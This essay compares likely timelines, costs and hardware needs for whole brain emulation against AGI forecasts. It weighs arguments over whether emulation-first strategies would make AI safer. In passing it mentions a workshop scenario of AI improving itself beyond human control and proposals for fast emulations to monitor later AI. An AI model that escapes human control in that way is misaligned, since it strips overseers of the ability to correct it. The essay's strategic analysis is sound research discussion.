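A human brain emulation is unlikely to arrive before very capable AI. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), Maximilian Schons, a physician who led the State of Brain Emulation report, puts the first one in the late 2040s, assuming generous funding and no major setbacks. Two founders of Google DeepMind think AI with broadly human abilities is likely before 2030. For emulation to come first, AI would have to take about two decades longer than they expect, or governments would have to pause its development.

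### Which steps have to wait

The table combines the steps and estimates in Schons's guide with the mouse and human budgets in his essay for Asimov Press.

| Step | What it must wait for | Estimated time and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Emulate an animal with under a million neurons, such as a fly or larval fish | Nothing | 3–8 years, about $100 million |
| Trace neurons without human proofreaders | Nothing | 3–5 years, $5–50 million |
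| Test whether structure predicts function | Nothing to start, but small-animal data would help | 2–10 years, $50–100 million |
| Map a whole mouse brain | Cheap tracing | $200–300 million for the first |
| Emulate a mouse | All of the above | Mid-2030s, about $1 billion |
| Scan and emulate a human brain | A tested mouse emulation | Late 2040s, tens of billions |

The first three steps would take 8 to 23 years in sequence, but only 3 to 10 if different teams worked on them at the same time. Researchers could also map a mouse brain before the fly work is finished. If that work later showed that an emulation needs a protein they hadn't labelled, they would have to scan another mouse, because the same brain can't be scanned twice. That mistake would be tolerable, since Schons expects further mouse maps to cost $50–75 million each. The same mistake with a human brain would waste billions of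 dollars.

The $100 million budget for a small animal is probably too low. It covers 50 whole-brain recordings with perturbations and a wiring map for each recorded animal, but it has no figure for the extra experiments on plasticity and neuromodulation because Schons considers their cost too uncertain to guess.

The test of structure and function is the most uncertain step. If it fails, researchers will need to record most of a mouse's neurons, and on current trends that technology is 20 to 50 years behind brain mapping. Schons suggests recording two cubic millimetres of each mouse's brain for ten hours, then mapping the same tissue. He doesn't know whether a useful model would need 100, 1,000 or 10,000 cubic millimetre-hours of data. He hopes to bring the price down to $0.5–5 million per cubic millimetre. At that price, with ten hours of recording per cubic millimetre, 100 cubic millimetre-hours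 would cost $5–50 million, 1,000 would cost $50–500 million, and 10,000 would cost $0.5–5 billion. His budget for this step would cover 100, but would cover 1,000 only if the price were near the bottom of his range.

### The cost of a wiring map

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in the original worm connectome cost $16,500 to reconstruct, compared with roughly $100 in recent larval zebrafish projects, a 165-fold fall in about four decades. Mouse neurons are larger and more branched, and proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. According to Asimov Press, for a whole connectome to cost about a billion dollars, the total price must fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and to $0.01 for a human, one ten-thousandth of the zebrafish price.

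Longer neurons are harder to trace because errors accumulate. Suppose software makes a mistake in one of every 100,000 slices, and each slice is 40 nanometres thick. An axon one centimetre long crosses 250,000 slices, so the software makes 2.5 mistakes on average and traces the whole axon correctly only about 8 per cent of the time.

According to E11 Bio (2025), a non-profit research organisation, tracing about 1,500 neurons in the MICrONS data took more than a million manual corrections, or over 650 per neuron. The Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it $7–21 billion. E11 Bio (2024) puts proofreading at more than 95 per cent of a project's total cost. E11 Bio has an interest in the problem because it is developing protein "barcodes" that would let software recognise pieces of the same neuron without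 following it from slice to slice.

AI is already reducing the work of proofreading. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research, lets proofreaders cover about 84 times as much tissue per hour as the Wellcome estimate assumed. If that rate held for a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost roughly $80–250 million, about as much as imaging. Schons reports that the time needed to process a mouse brain scan on 1,000 graphics processors (GPUs) has also fallen, from 226 years in 2022 to one or two years now.

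A human brain would cost far more. Schons's simple extrapolation for Asimov Press puts the first human connectome at about $100 billion at current equipment prices, so his budget of tens of billions for a complete human emulation assumes that costs keep falling. Forrest Collman, a neuroscientist who worked on MICrONS, told The New York Times in 2025 that mapping a human brain "feels like outside the range of what is possible".

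### Mouse brain mapping in 2026

Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. The main American effort is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) started in 2023. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* gives the programme's goal as a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain and a less detailed one of the human brain. The programme planned to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

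One of its projects, led from Harvard, aimed to map 10 cubic millimetres around the hippocampus. The whole brain is 50 times larger, according to the grant summary, NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS*. The Allen Institute's *Projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque* describes another project with a 10-cubic-millimetre target.

In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled two grants for the Harvard-led work as part of wider cuts to the university. The grants had provided more than $4 million, according to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*. Harvard offered temporary support, and the researchers looked into moving the grant to another institution. The grants were worth far less than a mouse connectome would cost, but the project was meant to show that the method could scale to a whole brain.

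Some connectome researchers have chosen other goals. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the images for the first complete adult fly brain map, now leads a $19 million effort to make connectome technology available to more biologists. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that he plans many smaller, comparative projects instead of another "Mount Everest". Meanwhile, Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, present a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system.

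### Emulation dates and AI forecasts

Schons estimates that a mouse brain could be emulated in the mid-2030s and a human brain in the late 2040s, dates he calls optimistic. His more conservative estimates add 10 to 20 years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, which puts a human emulation between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. The gap between mouse and human comes partly from a thousandfold difference in scale. A thousandfold fall in costs would take about 20 years if they halved every two years, but could take less than ten if they fell as quickly as the cost of DNA sequencing did.

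Both dates are for a generic brain built from many individuals' data. Copying a particular person, with their memories and personality, would probably take longer.

Forecast timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, are much shorter. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported in October that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. In November, fellow co-founder Shane Legg provisionally put the chance of what he calls "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

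If Hassabis and Legg are right, AGI could arrive before the first convincing emulation of a fly. They help run a company trying to build AGI and may be too confident, and they may mean different things by the term. But if AGI arrived in the late 2030s, ten years later than Hassabis expects, researchers might have emulated a mouse and would still be about a decade from emulating a human, even on Schons's optimistic dates.

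### If very capable AI comes first

Emulation might then arrive fairly soon after AGI, because AI could do much of the remaining research. A 2026 forum memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates how long this would take. Its author assumes that a superintelligent AI makes tracing essentially free and designs the experiments, so the remaining delays are physical. Three steps have to happen mostly in order:

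1. Learn the rules by which neurons respond and change, using batches of cultured neurons (3–12 months).
2. Scan and emulate at least one mouse, then check the result against real behaviour (2–4 months).
3. Scan a human brain and reconstruct it (2–4 months).

The author estimates that the sequence would take about six months at the very optimistic end and could easily take more than a year. The shortest times for the stages actually add up to seven months, and the longest to 20. The shortest schedule requires simulations to replace most experiments, every stage to work the first time, and equipment costing on the order of $10 billion. The author made these estimates with help from the AI model Claude and describes them as rough.

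How long the human scan takes depends mainly on the number of microscopes. With one current expansion microscopy method, a single microscope would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain. Newer optics are 56 times faster, which would cut the time to about 16,000 years, so about 16,000 microscopes could finish in one year. By the memo's estimate, a one-year scan would require 1,500 to 4,000 workers at the peak, including those who build the microscopes, and $1–2 billion in microscope parts.

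A scan lasting two to four months would therefore need 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes. The table varies only the number of microscopes and keeps the author's times for the first two steps.

| Microscopes | Human scan | All three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 3 months | 8–19 months |
| 32,000 | 6 months | 11–22 months |
| 16,000 | 12 months | 17–28 months |
| 8,000 | 24 months | 29–40 months |

Even the longest of these times may be too short. The faster optics don't yet have enough resolution to trace neurons, and 64,000 microscopes with today's slower optics would take 14 years. If researchers needed four rounds of staining to label enough proteins, imaging would take about four times as long with the same equipment. The totals also leave out any wait for factories to build the microscopes. And the schedule goes straight from cultured neurons to a mouse, with no time set aside for emulating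 a fly or a fish first.

Animal experiments also limit how fast researchers can check an emulation. To find out whether an emulated mouse learns and forgets normally over three months, they need three months of data from real mice. They could collect some of it in advance, but not the data for tests they think of only after seeing the emulation fail.

### Computers for a human emulation

Computers are less likely to delay the sequence. The memo estimates that one human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of GPU used for AI, at a cost of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. It cites a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, so an emulation using 20,000 would take up 0.05 per cent of the supply.

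The number of GPUs needed depends mostly on memory. The emulation has to store the state of 170 trillion synapses, which takes an estimated 3 to 5 petabytes even when most of them are idle. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing 3 petabytes takes 37,500 of them. Using only 10,000 would mean compressing the data or leaving out many weak synapses, and nobody has shown that an emulation would still behave correctly after either change.

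Adding GPUs would not make the emulation run much faster, because they have to exchange signals after every step. If each step represents 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, running at five times normal speed leaves 20 microseconds per step. With 20,000 GPUs, calculating the neurons' activity would take about 11 microseconds, leaving about 9 for the synapses and communication. At ten times normal speed, each step would have to finish in 10 microseconds, which is less than the neuron calculations alone would take.

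No existing simulation comes close to this performance. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 GPUs, and the model took ten hours to produce five minutes of activity. Its wiring was based on an MRI scan of the lead researcher's brain, with about 600 synapses per neuron, several times fewer than a real brain has. Zanichelli and colleagues also identify memory and the connections between processors as the main hardware limits. Better chips should help with both, and the AI industry is already paying for their development.

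### What could make emulation come first?

AI could speed up emulation research before it reaches human level, as it already has with tracing. In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons doubts that such gains will multiply across a process with dozens of dependent steps, many of them limited by chemistry. If a 20-year programme had 8 years of analysis and 12 of laboratory work, making the analysis 100 times faster would cut the total to about 12 years. Speeding up the analysis further would save at most another month, so a larger saving would require AI to reduce the number of experiments too. Saving eight years would be a large improvement, but human emulation would still arrive well after the AI in Hassabis's forecast.

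More money would help most with steps that teams can do in parallel. Spending specifically on emulation is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, according to the memo, so a billion dollars would be 10 to 50 times current annual spending. The field has too few specialists to spend that much quickly, and the memo predicts basically no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away. Spending on the scale of the AI industry could shift the dates substantially, but nobody has proposed a source for it.

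Schons argues that organisation matters too. The Human Genome Project involved thousands of scientists, whereas MICrONS lists about 100 contributors and the project that mapped the first adult fly brain lists about 300. He proposes a "brain fab", a single facility where staff would record, scan and model brains on an industrial scale.

A pause in AI development would change the comparison most, but its effect depends on when it began. If governments halted development at today's level, the pause would have to last into the late 2040s, even on Schons's optimistic dates. If they waited until AI could do most of the research, a pause of one or two years might be enough.

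Suppose a pause is equally likely to collapse in any given month and lasts two years on average. The chance that it survives for T months is then

P = e^(−T/24)

This gives a 75 per cent chance of finishing in time on the seven-month schedule, 43 per cent on the 20-month schedule and 31 per cent on the 28-month schedule. If emulation took 20 years, the chance would be less than 1 in 20,000. The shorter schedules also require governments to let researchers use very capable AI for emulation while preventing anyone from using it to build more powerful AI.

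## What does this order of research mean for plans to make AI safer through emulation?

The order of research weakens the case for racing to emulate a human brain. An emulation would probably have to learn from experience before it could do much useful safety research, so researchers would first have to find the rules by which neurons change. A company building AI modelled on the brain could use those rules before anyone had built an emulation. Mapping the brain's wiring carries less risk of helping such companies, but it wouldn't by itself produce an emulation that could do safety research.

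### The case for emulation first

An emulation-first strategy aims to reduce the risk from advanced AI by producing human brain emulations before, or instead of, other advanced AI. A faithful copy of a person would have that person's values, so nobody would need to work out how to write human values into software. Researchers could choose someone trustworthy to emulate, study the emulation as it thinks, and run many fast copies to work on the safety of later AI systems.

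The idea had early support. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* describes an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, in which the vast majority thought emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. Salamon gave a talk on the subject in 2011, based on joint work with Carl Shulman. Both worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit (MIRI, 2014). Salamon argued that people already know a lot about human psychology, which would help them select candidates for emulation and design institutions with the right incentives. She also argued that fast emulations could monitor later, less humanlike AI. Her talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, treats emulation as a step towards safe AI rather than a stable end point.

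A workshop after the 2011 summit discussed the question again. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) cites the workshop's report as an example of the traditional view among people worried about AI, that getting emulation first would be desirable but is unrealistic.

Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg argued in their 2013 paper *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. More tentatively, they suggested that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. The evidence from worms and flies makes that order hard to follow, because a scan alone doesn't let researchers run a faithful copy.

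Some groups still discuss emulation as a response to AI risk. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* describes a workshop that Randal Koene opened with a scenario in which AI suddenly improves itself beyond human control. Other emulation researchers have different goals. Eon Systems doesn't mention AI safety in its account of the virtual fly, which it calls a research and demonstration platform. The company wants to explore how much behaviour follows from structure, and it is drafting a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation is. In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons recommends using emulation to study the computational solutions that evolution has found, so that people can apply them elsewhere. Critics of emulation research regard that kind of use as the main danger.

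### Would a copy keep its human values?

A copy of a person's brain would inherit their values only if it were accurate in the ways that matter for those values, and small errors in how it learns might be enough to change it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the forum memo on timing, points out that some antidepressants change how people process emotions, benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, and a tiny variation in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. By contrast, people who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak. According to the memo, an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would therefore probably stay coherent but drift away from the original person. In a worse case, it could be "effectively drunk or insane".

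The comparison is rough, because these drugs also change how neurons signal from moment to moment. But it suggests that an emulation could pass an interview on its first day and be unreliable a month later. A researcher quoted by the McGovern Institute also says scientists have no consensus on what counts as a good enough emulation.

Using machine learning to fill gaps in the data would make the problem worse. Benson-Tilsen (2026), in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, points out that it is much easier to find a component that works than the one a human brain uses. Suppose nobody can measure how a type of neuron learns, so researchers train an artificial network to stand in for it. The emulation might behave like the person for 30 seconds, then slowly diverge as the network's non-human way of learning changes the rest of the model. As researchers fill more gaps this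 way, they have less reason to expect the emulation to have human values.

How serious this is depends on what researchers train the model to do. Training on a task can produce several different solutions, as it did in Lappalainen and colleagues' fly models. Training a model to match how living neurons respond to stimulation leaves less room for a non-human solution. Benson-Tilsen's objection is therefore also a reason to do perturbation experiments, though they would have to cover learning over days and weeks to answer it fully.

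Even a perfect copy of a person's brain might not be safe. The memo expresses doubt that a person would stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances, and notes that AI companies will have put far more work into testing and aligning their models. Commenters on Benson-Tilsen's post add that a greatly enhanced emulation would have enormous power over everyone else, and that powerful people have often treated the powerless badly.

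### How long would an emulation have to work?

One commenter on the post imagines snapshots of a person that behave accurately for a limited time. Each snapshot could pass parts of a problem to other copies, so many short-lived copies might do long-term research. Benson-Tilsen offered guesses about whether such a system could save the world within five years.

| Accurate for | Benson-Tilsen's guess |
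|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Quite sceptical |
| 30 minutes | Still quite sceptical |
| 5–10 hours | Starting to be plausible, but perhaps 100 to 10,000 times less efficient than ordinary people |
| 1 month | Probably enough |

He acknowledges that these are guesses and suggests improving them by asking scientists about a problem that took them six months. The scientists would judge whether, if they had written the best possible briefing after three months and handed it to colleagues, the colleagues could have finished the work in another four and a half months.

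A frozen emulation, which can't form lasting memories, might belong near the top of the table. Benson-Tilsen thinks a one-minute human would be about as useful as a modern language model. The safety research that emulation's advocates hope for would probably need an emulation that learns, so that research would have to come after the hardest and least certain experiments in the sequence.

Research by the first emulations would also be expensive. By the memo's estimate, an hour of an emulated expert's work would cost $8,000–40,000, or 40 to 200 times the cost of hiring the same person. One per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2026 could run about 20 emulations or thousands of copies of an AI model. Large numbers of fast emulated researchers are therefore unlikely at first.

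An emulation might be more useful as an object of study. A reviewer of Byrnes's post suggests that an AI could study one to infer human values, even if the emulation ran too slowly to do any work. The memo's author thinks researchers can learn about values more cheaply from living people and from language models trained on human writing. That seems right for most everyday judgements. An emulation might reveal more about how someone's values would change after centuries of reflection, but only if it changed as the person would have.

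### Bostrom's objection

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that progress towards one technology can bring another with it, an effect he called technology coupling. Pursuing emulation to make AI safer might first produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying anyone's brain. Such an AI wouldn't inherit a person's values, and its builders might not understand the parts they had borrowed. Bostrom thought it could be more dangerous than AI designed from scratch.

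He also pointed out that people would probably go on to build other AI after emulations, so the world would have to get through two dangerous transitions. If r_E is the chance of catastrophe from emulations, and r_A is the chance of catastrophe from the AI that follows, then

total risk = r_E + (1 − r_E) · r_A

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI without emulations carries a 20 per cent risk and emulations themselves carry a 5 per cent risk. Getting emulations first is then safer only if they reduce the later risk from AI to below about 16 per cent. They might do that if they had decades of working time to spend on safety. But if AGI arrives before emulations, as current forecasts suggest, the world will face much of the risk from AI without their help.

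### Partial emulations come first

Benson-Tilsen extends Bostrom's objection. Some components of a brain are much harder to measure and model than others, so researchers will solve them gradually. Along the way they will be able to build partial emulations, which capture only some of the brain's working mechanisms. AI companies are better than emulation researchers at turning such pieces into products, but a safe human emulation needs nearly all of them. Benson-Tilsen concludes that solving almost all the problems would be great, but that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of them would be quite bad.

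A simple inequality captures the trade-off. Let p be the chance that a programme finishes a human emulation in time to help, and B the benefit if it does. Let q be the chance that it makes dangerous AI easier to build, and H the harm from that. The programme is worthwhile if

p · B > q · H

If p is 2 per cent and q is 20 per cent, for instance, the benefit must be more than ten times the harm. The long sequence of experiments keeps p low but affects q less, because a useful partial result could come at many points along the way.

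A commenter objects that researchers can already read every activation inside an AI model and still don't know how it thinks, so copying neurons might not reveal how the brain works. Benson-Tilsen replies that nobody would have to understand the copy. Someone could take an emulated mouse cortex, enlarge it, and train it as a component of an AI system.

Nobody has shown that this would work. The nearest example in this field is Jin and colleagues' quick-learning controller for a virtual fly. It suggests that engineers can benefit from biological wiring without understanding it, though a fly's walking is much simpler than general intelligence.

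Partial results could also help with safety. A comment under *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces might arrive long before emulations and help people align AI. Benson-Tilsen would accept some risk for interfaces that made people more intelligent, but doesn't see how to build them.

### How much has neuroscience helped AI so far?

Neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI progress. The memo includes a list of 20 major ideas in AI, prepared with Claude's help. Only two, neural networks and the convolutional networks used for images, drew heavily on neuroscience. Five have a weak connection to it, and 13, including the transformer design behind modern language models, have none.

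The memo uses this history to estimate how much a $100 million investment in emulation would speed up AI:

share of AI progress due to neuroscience × investment's share of relevant neuroscience
≈ 3% × 7% ≈ 0.2%

That is less than a day for each year left before AGI. The higher estimate, about four days, allows for a 20 per cent chance per decade of a breakthrough that saves five years.

Benson-Tilsen thinks AI has borrowed little from neuroscience because neuroscience hasn't got very far, and that a project close to a working emulation would offer much more. The two views are compatible. A small programme that never finds the brain's learning rules would do little harm, but it also wouldn't bring a human emulation much closer. The estimate is less informative about a large programme that succeeds.

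Some companies already want what such a programme might find. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that Flourish plans to study the cortex with electron microscopes in its own laboratory, to find ways of building AI that uses less power. The company also plans to release a model that can learn continuously. *Digital minds in 2025* reports that the Astera Institute plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years on research into how the brain produces intelligence and conscious experience. Both organisations have far more money than emulation research does.

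This shows that investors expect brains to be useful for AI, but it doesn't show that they are right. It also affects the argument in opposite ways. Flourish could quickly use findings from an emulation project, but if it discovers the brain's learning rules by itself, the emulation project has less left to reveal.

### Is mapping the wiring safer?

The 2011 workshop argued against speeding up emulation research, but a commenter in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* understood its argument to allow that some subtopics might be worth accelerating. Connectomics is the best-known candidate.

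Byrnes divides the brain into two kinds of region. The cortex, striatum, cerebellum and thalamus run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain circuits for innate drives, including the social instincts behind compassion. He wants researchers to understand the drives first, preferably long before they understand learning, because if they understood learning first, people could build AI that learns like a brain without knowing how to make it care about anyone.

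A connectome of the cortex mostly shows what an animal has learned, much as the weights of an artificial network show the result of its training, and it reveals the training procedure only indirectly. But the hypothalamus and brainstem have many small circuits with separate jobs, so their wiring shows more about how they work. In the comments under Benson-Tilsen's post, Byrnes estimates that there are a few thousand such groups of neurons and that laboratories characterise about ten a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years, but a connectome could show which ones to study first.

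Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen disagree less than their titles suggest. Byrnes agrees with Benson-Tilsen that a project aiming for a full human emulation would probably do harm. Benson-Tilsen thinks a project limited to connectomics wouldn't produce an emulation, and he isn't sure whether it would help AI companies. But he worries that publishing a mouse connectome would make a partial emulation easier. Byrnes replies that tens of thousands of papers already describe the mouse cortex and the MICrONS data are public, so a full map would add little.

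Byrnes's argument is weaker if emulation also requires perturbation experiments and knowledge of learning rules. A map of the cortex doesn't show how the brain learns, which makes mapping comparatively safe but also means that a map isn't enough for an emulation. Experiments that reveal how cortical synapses change would supply the knowledge he wants to delay.

The part of Byrnes's argument about drives holds up better, though a wiring map won't be enough to explain them either. The hypothalamus makes heavy use of neuropeptides, which a connectome doesn't show, so researchers would need to label those molecules and stimulate the circuits in living animals. These experiments fit the order Byrnes prefers because they would show how a brain produces a drive such as hunger or loneliness without showing how its cortex learns.

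Two difficulties remain. A cheap method for stimulating and labelling neurons in the hypothalamus would probably also work in the cortex, and its developers can't control how others use it. Byrnes also suspects that human social drives differ from those of other animals, even chimpanzees. If so, a mouse connectome would answer only part of the question. The human connectome he hopes for might not exist until the 2040s or later.

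Byrnes sees a further benefit in having human connectomes ready in advance, because an emulation might follow almost as soon as researchers understood the brain well enough to build brain-like AI. With strict secrecy, the world might have a few years in which emulations were the only brain-like AI. But he lists reasons why emulation could still take years longer than brain-like AI. For example, engineers could replace a component they didn't understand with an artificial one, which would be good enough for AI but not for a copy of a person.

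### Four strategies compared

Each of the main proposals depends on a scientific assumption that researchers could test.

| Strategy | What it assumes | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Race to a full emulation | Researchers can copy a brain, including how it learns, before anyone turns the same findings into AI | A partial model of cortex improves AI while emulated animals still fail tests of learning |
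| Connectomics only | Wiring reveals a lot about innate drives and little about learning | Stimulating the hypothalamus has effects that its wiring doesn't help to predict, or maps of cortex reveal how it learns |
| Approximate models of human thought or values | A model can judge and change as people do without copying their neurons | Models that match people in familiar situations diverge from them in new ones, or after learning |
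| Emulation after a pause in AI | Researchers can finish during the pause without producing the AI that it forbids | The learning rules take decades to find, or partial emulations work well as AI |

The evidence doesn't support the view that the work remaining for **a full race** is mostly a matter of size. Researchers haven't shown that they can emulate even a fly's learning, and they can't record most of a mouse's brain to check their work. Clark (2026), in *The First whole-brain emulation*, quotes an announcement of the virtual fly that calls the mouse a question "of scale, not of kind". A full race would look easier if that were true.

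Benson-Tilsen thinks it is implausible that such a large and varied programme could keep its partial results secret from AI companies, though this is possible in principle. This is partly because staff change jobs and partly because news that a method works encourages others to try it. He also doubts that a project could succeed by copying a brain without trying to understand it. Work on the models in this field supports this doubt, since their builders had to test small parts and fill gaps at every stage.

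Working on small animals first has one advantage for safety. 80,000 Hours argues in *Whole brain emulation* that emulating simpler animals would give society warning that human emulations were coming. However, AI companies would also learn from the results which methods work.

**Approximate models** can be built without most of this research sequence. Researchers could train a model on a person's behaviour or brain recordings, or build an AI with drives modelled on human ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* calls the second kind "social-instinct AGI" and contrasts it with AGI that people keep under control.

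Like the diary-trained language model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, these models can reproduce a person's opinions without forming new ones as the person would. Researchers could test for this by recording people's judgements, giving the people and the models several months of new experiences, and comparing how their judgements change.

Another option is distillation, in which engineers train a small, low-compute network to imitate a full emulation. The memo's author thinks it might work for a few seconds of behaviour but is much less confident about months or years. Distillation wouldn't shorten the research sequence either, because researchers would need the full emulation first.

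**Emulation after a pause** fits the likely order of events best, because very capable AI could help with the research. One commenter under Benson-Tilsen's post argues that a ban on AGI would make spillover irrelevant. The commenter also argues that researchers can measure progress on emulation by testing an emulated mouse, whereas it is hard to tell whether work on AI alignment is succeeding.

Benson-Tilsen replies that emulation research is itself research into general intelligence, so it would weaken the pause. If a pause has the same chance of collapsing each month it lasts, and leaked findings cut its average length from two years to one, its chance of lasting 20 months falls from 43 to 19 per cent.

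The memo's author considers how much it would help to spend money on emulation now, in case a pause happens later. If the pause has a chance h of collapsing each month, and emulation takes T months, then finishing Δ months sooner raises the chance of success by about

h · Δ · e^(−hT)

This is largest when the average pause is as long as the work (h = 1/T). The author estimates that spending $100 million now would save 0.3 months of a 12-month programme, which gives at most 0.9 percentage points, and uses 0.3 percentage points as a more realistic figure. The author also assumes a 1 per cent chance that emulations are useful and governments agree to a pause, and that emulations would then reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying these figures gives an overall reduction in risk of about three in a million.

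The 1 per cent comes from multiplying two guesses of 10 per cent. If both were 50 per cent, the final result would rise from 3 to 75 in a million. The calculation is a reason to doubt that funding emulation now would do much for AI safety, but it leaves out the value of the same research for medicine and neuroscience.

Secure computers should come before the first human emulation, because someone who stole an emulation could copy or alter a person without consent. Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that emulation would be comparatively safe if people could protect their computers, and more likely to destabilise world politics if attackers could easily steal computing power.

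To find errors in a human emulation, researchers would have to run faulty versions, some of which might suffer. This is a reason to find as many errors as possible in animal emulations first, and perhaps to emulate monkeys after mice and before people, even though this would make the pause longer and harder to maintain.
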